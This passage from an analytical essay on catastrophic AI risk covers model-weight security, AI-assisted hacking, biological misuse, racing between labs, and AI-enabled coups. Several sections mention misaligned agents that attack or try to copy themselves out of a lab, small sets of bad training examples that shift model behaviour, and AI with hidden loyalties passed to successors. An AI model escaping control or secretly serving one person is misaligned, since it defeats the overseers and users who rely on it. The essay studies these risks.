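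Research ideas are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods used to build better models are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can leak in a short conversation. A state that learned enough of these methods could train its own powerful model, though it would still need the computing power.

### Sabotage

RAND's levels cover only theft, and a system that is good at preventing theft may still be open to sabotage. Limiting outgoing data makes it harder to steal terabytes of data, but it would not stop a saboteur, who may need to make only a small change. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, and their results suggest that a fairly small set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of those examples. Vetting suppliers, checking systems against a trusted version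 and giving fewer people access would help against both theft and sabotage.

Sabotage is worrying because the victims go on trusting the model. Even if a model suddenly gave an army disastrous advice, investigators might struggle to tell whether an enemy had tampered with it or ordinary training had gone wrong. But for sabotage to cause a catastrophe, many important institutions would have to rely on the same model, and the fault would have to go unnoticed through months of everyday use.

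### Hackers who use public models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out autonomous attacks. By September 2026, it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the operations in its September report, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

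One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa. Suspected members of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another attack, they used one stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

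These are serious crimes, but the harm was mostly stolen data and extortion. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. It found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. That is encouraging, though an attacker skilled enough to get past those models' safeguards might also be able to avoid detection.

A catastrophe would require attackers to disable essential services on a huge scale and keep them disabled. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They listed hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The companies know the technology well, but several also sell the AI they recommend for defence.

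### Biological weapons

A biological attack is a more direct path to mass death than hacking, because a pathogen can spread by itself. The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI makes such an attack much easier.

Laboratory work is still a major obstacle for beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on work with viruses. Those with AI help did about 1.4 times as well as those without, but the margin of error (0.74 to 2.62 times) was wide enough that the help may have made no difference. Only about 5% of those with AI help and 7% of those without completed the core series of tasks.

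Experts have more to gain from a model's help. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario that scored 0.64 on average with the model's help and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully viable. The test covered only written plans, so it does not show how much the model would help experts in a laboratory, where they might notice and fix a plan's mistakes.

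Records of real use are more troubling, though hard to interpret. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In a separate case, a researcher was planning to alter a bird-flu virus in ways that could make it more dangerous to mammals. Anthropic's filters had kept the researcher from using its better models, and the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. The company does not regard its cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

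The filters blocked much less in two cases that involved toxins. They let most of the work through by design, because the same research could lead to painkillers and other medicines, and no filter can reliably infer a user's intent from a technical question. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer such abilities is to verify who the users are. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, also wants to restrict them to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. These restrictions would hinder terrorists more than states, which can create convincing institutions for their scientists or use their own models.

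### Mythos and the flaws in everyone's software

Attackers can also use AI to find unknown weaknesses. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first.

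Some security practitioners thought the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model was excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in practice, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tests the claims against public evidence by separating the skill of finding a flaw from that of turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

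The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it wastes less of people's time, because it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

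UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, which supports the view that Mythos Preview was a real advance. But the simulations have no active defenders, so success in them does not show that a model could take down a well-run power company.

Developers now consider such abilities dangerous enough to restrict. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially have access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

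### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature method designed to withstand future quantum computers. The research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

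Other people could easily check the result, because anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the secret keys, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement, PostQuantum.com reported. No system in use depended on HAWK, so the practice of attacking new methods before adopting them succeeded. Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks AI became good at this work at almost the best possible time, because the world is already replacing its older cryptography and needs to know which new methods to trust.

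The discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December is more serious because it concerns cryptography that already protects the internet. Each company separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods but say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for resisting quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid and also sees no immediate threat, according to The Record.

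The public cannot judge how much time remains. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, so others may make them too. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving their own systems to the new standards, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and local governments with old equipment will probably take much longer. The new standards also cannot protect encrypted messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded.

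### Does protecting weights only buy time?

The strongest objection to putting weight security first is that other developers will soon release open-weight models with similar abilities. Anyone can download these models, and nobody can recall them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so these figures do not show whether the gap grew between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

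Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that someone has already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A developer could spend billions on reaching SL5, and half a year later criminals could still download a model nearly as good as the one it had protected.

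AISI replies that the gap gives defenders time to prepare. Project Glasswing depended on this gap, because organisations could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws before attackers had anything comparable. If someone had stolen and published the weights in April, defenders would have lost that head start.

The seven-month head start helps only if people use it to fix flaws and deliver the repairs. That is enough time to update a browser many times, but not to replace a water company's control systems. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the repaired version, for about $1,000 each. A company that finds a flaw early but takes weeks to deliver the repair may therefore reveal the flaw to attackers before its users are protected.

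The published gap also understates what a thief could gain. It compares models that outsiders can test, but Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have much more powerful unreleased ones. Someone who stole one of those could skip well over seven months of progress. For a state hoping to automate its own AI research, that might matter more than any single cyberattack.

Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models shortly before it released GLM-5.3. If distillation helped narrow the gap between American and Chinese models, better security could widen it. It is unclear by how much, because Chinese developers have capable researchers and would make progress without copying anyone.

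These replies are good reasons to protect weights, especially those of unreleased models, but not to rely on secrecy alone. If any one of a million people could use an ability to cause a catastrophe, a delay of several months is useful mainly for building defences that will still work once the ability spreads, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Without such defences, every developer able to build a model with that ability would have to agree not to release it.

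### The model and the staff are already inside

Another objection is that a company could keep out every thief and still lose control of its own model. Even perfect protection from outsiders would not have prevented the July attack, which began inside OpenAI's test environment, or the takeover Cotra imagines, which begins inside an AI company.

But many of the measures that stop thieves would also hinder a rogue agent. A limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights both apply whether a spy or the model itself is trying to copy them. An agent that could not copy itself to outside servers would be much easier to shut down.

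These measures are less useful against harm that an agent can do without leaving the data centre, such as sabotaging research or misleading staff. They are even less useful against the company's leaders, who don't need to steal the model because they already decide who may use it and for what.

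## How much of the danger comes from competition?

AI company leaders already know about many of the dangers described so far, because their own staff found them. Some people therefore see competition as the deeper cause of catastrophic risk. They argue that companies and governments accept known risks because anyone who stops to address them will fall behind. If so, better alignment methods and stronger security may achieve less than their inventors hope, since developers will be tempted to skip whatever slows them down.

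Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, writes in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recover much of the enormous cost of a leading model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period, which puts commercial pressure on developers to release quickly.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

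A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the strength of the rivalry. The value of *e* ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins safely, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. By going just below it, the follower wins and can expect a payoff of about *s* − *d*. By letting the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works safely with probability *s*. Undercutting therefore pays only if

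*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*).

The right-hand side equals *s* − *se*. Cancelling *s* leaves *se* > *d*, or *s* > *d*/*e*.

Whenever the leader's safety is above *d*/*e*, the follower will undercut it. The leader can then win again by cutting its own precautions slightly, the follower can respond in the same way, and both become less safe. This stops when the leader's safety has fallen to *d*/*e*, because the follower no longer gains by undercutting. The leader has no reason to go lower, since it is already winning and would only add risk. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader settles at *s* = min(1, *d*/*e*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

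With a lead of 0.3 and the strongest rivalry (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. To overtake, the follower would have to abandon every precaution, which would make disaster certain. If the rivalry is half as strong (*e* = 0.5), the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to it (0.6 × 0.5). If *e* were 0.3 or less, the leader could take every precaution without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

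Both teams in this model know the odds exactly and neither wants a disaster, so warning them about the danger would change nothing. Telling them about each other's capabilities would increase the risk. Suppose that *e* = 1 and that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give a 50% risk of disaster for two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If the teams know both capabilities, the average risk rises to 67%. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. The risk rises because teams that know they are almost equally capable cut their precautions nearly to nothing, whereas teams without this knowledge cannot tell when a small cut would decide the race.

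This result counts against asking companies to publish more about their progress. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. They also suggest having fewer teams and reducing rivalry between them, for instance through joint projects or shared aims.

### What the model leaves out

The 70% is an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure *d* or *e* for real companies. The model leaves out the ways safety work can help a company compete, and to that extent it overestimates the danger. A bank will not buy an agent that might break into other companies' servers, so a developer that trains its models to respect limits may gain customers.

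It also has a single finish line, with no smaller accidents on the way to frighten the teams into slowing down. It has no governments, courts or public, and the teams cannot make agreements. (Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that agreements could help teams escape a dangerous race.)

Other simplifications make the race look safer than it is. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a careless real team in third place could cause one too. Real teams also disagree about how likely a disaster is. If each acts on its own estimate, the team that underestimates the danger most will take the fewest precautions, which gives it a better chance of winning.

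The model is most useful for showing what to look for in the real world. If it is right, close races between bitter rivals will be the most dangerous, and a company with a comfortable lead will be the most willing to slow down.

### Could competition disempower people if every AI system obeyed its owner?

The race model ends with an accident. A stronger claim is that competition could leave people powerless even if no AI system ever disobeyed. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made this case in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. ("Multipolar" means that many institutions and AI systems are involved and none of them dominates.)

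Critch imagines companies that begin to use AI to do managers' work. Companies that automate more of this work make decisions faster and take business from those that keep people in charge, so the others have to automate too. Automated mines, builders and power companies trade more and more with each other and depend less on human workers and customers. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are doing anything useful for people. Eventually the companies use up things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. No single company could stop the process by pulling out, because another would take over its business.

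Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended the argument from companies to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in another, for example if automated companies use their wealth to shape the law. Even if each step is legal, voluntary and profitable, people could end up unable to reverse the result.

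One objection is that the AI in these stories is implicitly misaligned. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who debated the scenario with Critch, saw it as largely a failure of alignment. An AI adviser that really served a shareholder would warn that the company was destroying the water supply. With millions of such advisers, people could surely organise to stop it.

This objection only partly succeeds, because knowing about a problem does not remove the incentive that causes it. A shareholder who makes one company slow down may lose money to its rivals' owners. But obedient AI systems might greatly reduce the work of negotiating agreements and checking that everyone keeps them, which would make competition easier to control than it is today.

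People might also stay powerful by owning the machines. Pensioners and landlords already have income and influence without working. But owners keep their property only as long as a state protects it, and most people own little. If a few thousand families owned nearly all the machines, humanity as a whole might keep control while almost everyone lost power.

Governments have also restrained harmful competition before, for instance by banning child labour, and a gradual process gives them time to act. No one has evidence for the later steps of either scenario. The claim is more convincing for competition between states than between companies, because a national government can force every company in the country to slow down at once, but no authority can do that to governments.

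### Safety promises that depend on rivals

More direct evidence comes from promises that companies made and later changed. Anthropic once committed to pausing training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled back this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while the others carried on.

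Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

The case for such a clause is reasonable. If criminals can already get a dangerous ability from a careless company, a careful company prevents little harm by withholding it. But this reasoning applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. A rival's badly controlled agents do not make a company's own agents less likely to escape, and two uncontrolled systems are worse than one. The clause also lets a company with money at stake judge whether its competitor's safeguards are good enough. If every developer had such a clause, a single careless release could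 lower standards across the industry.

These changes show that companies consider their rivals when writing policies, but the changes are weaker evidence of how companies act. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause and then paused anyway within months.

### The pauses of summer 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and on 18 August it was still waiting for evidence from smaller runs. It acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic then announced that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

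In the simplest version of a race, nobody slows down alone, so these pauses are evidence that competition does not fully determine what companies do. The evidence is limited because both companies had just had embarrassing incidents and were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so carelessness might have hurt them more than a short delay. Nolan suggests that the two were now competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

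Neither company has given outsiders a way to predict when it will pause next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many employees of the leading AI developers want their companies to be able to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack became known, they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories write that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They ask the US government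 to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now, which helps explain why so many senior people signed. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording.

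Only a small share of the companies' employees signed the letter. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories were 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and Google DeepMind's. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, or may not have heard about the letter in time.

The letter is strong evidence that people inside the companies feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure leaves them no choice. Blaming rivals is convenient for executives who would like to move fast anyway, and a company can endorse a future slowdown without changing its present plans.

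Nate Soares welcomed the letter's admission that society may need to buy time, but thought it understated the danger by using phrases such as "emerging risks", which hid what many signatories really feared. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, someone would close it immediately.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei went further than the letter in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the growth of their models' capabilities now. The first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of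 infected computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The essay has a plan in three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working on their premises in much the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
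3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are being kept.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It cannot take the second alone, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. One problem is that competition law, which protects customers from cartels, generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. It could therefore stop companies from agreeing to be careful.

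On 30 November, Amodei announced further voluntary measures. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work. The delay let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For example, a six-week delay would give up half of a three-month lead.

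Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. The Straits Times points out that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days and attributes the difference to the pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. The difference could matter if AI systems learn to build their successors quickly. Even if training took no time, waits of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, while 14-day waits would allow 26. For now, training takes long enough that a two-week wait probably has little effect. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

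This is some of the clearest evidence that competition weakens safety. The chief executive of a leading company has said publicly what would be prudent, and the company is doing less than a quarter of it. But Anthropic also accepted a six-week delay when nobody forced it to. That fits the race model, in which the leader has the most room for caution. A long delay by a company that is behind would be a better test of voluntary restraint.

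### Can competition make companies safer?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety, through what the essay calls a "race to the top". When people take a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

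That may well work for inexpensive practices that recruits can see. It is less likely to work for a six-month delay, which would cost a competitor far more money than disappointing a few job applicants would. Amodei also admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a company has more influence when it leads but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and draws other companies into both. If even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement in safety doesn't justify the race to superintelligence. Amodei believes that careful development can make the risks very small, so the two disagree mainly about whether the safest company is safe enough.

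Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company winning the race decide how fast it should go. A common speed limit would suit a leader very well, because rivals would find it harder to overtake. Amodei in effect answers by asking for laws that would also apply to Anthropic. The November essay proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

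### Which of these steps bind anyone?

President Trump brought several rival companies together on 29 September to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that it creates no legally binding rules. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

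A common standard can still help, even without penalties, because a company worries less about the cost of auditors if its rivals are hiring them too. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the month. But the Accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, and a company that broke its promise would risk little beyond bad publicity.

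A few days before the Accord, the US and China took a smaller step. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could stop a misunderstanding from turning into a conflict. If a group of rogue agents attacked Chinese power stations from American servers, for example, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But the channel does nothing to slow either country's developers, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

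Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. No government has signed it yet.

| Step | What it requires | What happens if someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | Nothing in future | Each company decides when to stop and restart |
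| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A delay before new models help to build their successors | Outside evaluators could report it, but Anthropic can change the rule |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing; it is a request to the US government | Not applicable |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Bad publicity; no legal penalty |
| US–China channel and dialogue | Talks about risks and incidents | Diplomatic embarrassment |
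| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | Not applicable |

Some American states have binding laws on frontier AI, but the lead lawmakers behind three of these laws think they are not enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they write that coordinated efforts to pace frontier development are "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe, and call on the companies to work together. A state can make developers publish their plans and report incidents, but it can do little about a race that extends across the country and abroad.

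### Would it be worse to fall behind China?

Many people in Washington think that slowing down is the greater danger. Newsday reported that in May 2026 Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an executive order on AI because of what was in an earlier version of the text. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Even that order relied on voluntary cooperation, and Trump later signed a version of it without a ceremony. In February, the American delegation to a summit in India had rejected global governance of AI altogether, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

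Besides prestige and profit, one argument for staying ahead is that a state with much better AI than its rivals might be able to break into their military networks and watch its own population more closely than any dictatorship has before. Its dominance might also be permanent, since AI could help its rulers stay in power. If democracies slow down and China does not, they may avoid a catastrophe caused by racing but make this outcome more likely.

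Anthropic holds a version of this view. In an analysis of two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, called for strong controls on exports to China in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal.

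Wanting a lead is compatible with wanting a slower pace. In the race model, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, so restricting China's access to advanced chips could make everyone safer. But a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to take those precautions. If a government treats every lost week as a defeat, as Trump's remark suggests, a large lead is no safer than a small one.

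The US lead may also be too short for Amodei's plan. In the September essay, he hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically dangerous. According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese open-weight model is only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Even if unreleased American models are further ahead, the US probably could not slow down by two years and keep its lead unless chip controls widened the gap considerably or China slowed down too. Agreement with China may therefore matter more to the plan than its place as the third step suggests.

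The case for racing depends heavily on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Suppose American leaders value a safe American victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe Chinese victory at 1 − *e*, and suppose China would have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If *e* is 0.8, letting China win is worth 0.18 to them (0.9 × 0.2), so they would rather win themselves even with an 80% chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.3, letting China win is worth 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7), and they should accept at most a 37% chance of disaster in order to win. People who agree completely about the technical dangers can therefore still disagree about whether to race.

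The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* questions whether American policymakers ever worked out what they would gain by winning the AI race. In its account, early concern about misuse of AI in general narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to concern that China might use AI as a strategic tool to gain "unspecified advantages". The US then set out to help its own companies reach AGI and to slow China down, and it introduced sweeping export controls in October 2022.

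The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a fuller case in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing is not in the interest of any major power, even a selfish one. They think a race greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, partly because it leaves too little time for safety research to be effective. They also argue that it makes nuclear war more likely, because a country that expected to lose permanently might attack while it still could.

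They also doubt that the winner would dominate the loser completely. A country with nuclear weapons could still deter an enemy that had better AI, at least until the enemy found a way to disable those weapons. If the prize is smaller than the racers believe, it justifies taking less risk than they think. Finally, they argue that countries don't have to choose between racing and surrendering, because international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

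Their first two arguments are strong. The third depends on whether each side could check what the other was doing. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but a satellite picture of a data centre does not show whether its computers are serving customers or training a dangerous model. Inspectors might be able to monitor the chips instead, since few companies can make the most advanced ones. Developing such methods would be useful even to people who want to race, because a government that later changed its mind would need them to trust any agreement.

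## Could selfish people be a bigger danger than AI systems?

A treaty between the US and China could end the race to build AI and still leave a handful of people in command of the most powerful systems. Some people think the greatest danger would be the ambition, greed or cruelty of those few. Obedient systems make this danger worse because they will carry out orders that a soldier or an accountant might refuse.

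This section is about people who already have power, since terrorists and criminals are mainly a security problem. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that large, established actors who use AI to seize or keep power probably deserve much more concern than small groups who use it to destroy things. His list of such actors starts with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. Amodei heads Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in putting AI companies last, though he could also have left them out.

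### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to take his orders, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off much of the city's electricity. Kapp had too few willing officials and workers to run the country, and he gave up after four days. Soldiers can refuse too. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

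*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control, draws on research into why rulers need their armed forces for protection but also fear being removed by them. Some rulers therefore divide their forces, for instance by keeping a palace guard separate from the army, so that no single commander can take over.

AI could remove much of this dependence. Drones could replace soldiers, and agents could replace the officials who collect taxes, read intercepted messages and draw up lists of suspects. Amodei points out that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that a government run through AI would not face those limits. But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that AI makes rulers dependent on the agents and on the companies that supply them.

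### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought made the fullest case for taking this danger seriously in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They identify three risk factors.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Human employees obey their boss within limits, and some will resign or talk to a journalist when the boss goes too far. A leader could have AI systems trained to obey without such limits. This wouldn't have to be secret, since a government could present it as an ordinary chain of command. It becomes dangerous once the systems have replaced enough of the people who might have refused.

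An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it behaves normally for everyone while secretly serving one person. That person could then gain influence over systems that other people bought and trust. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

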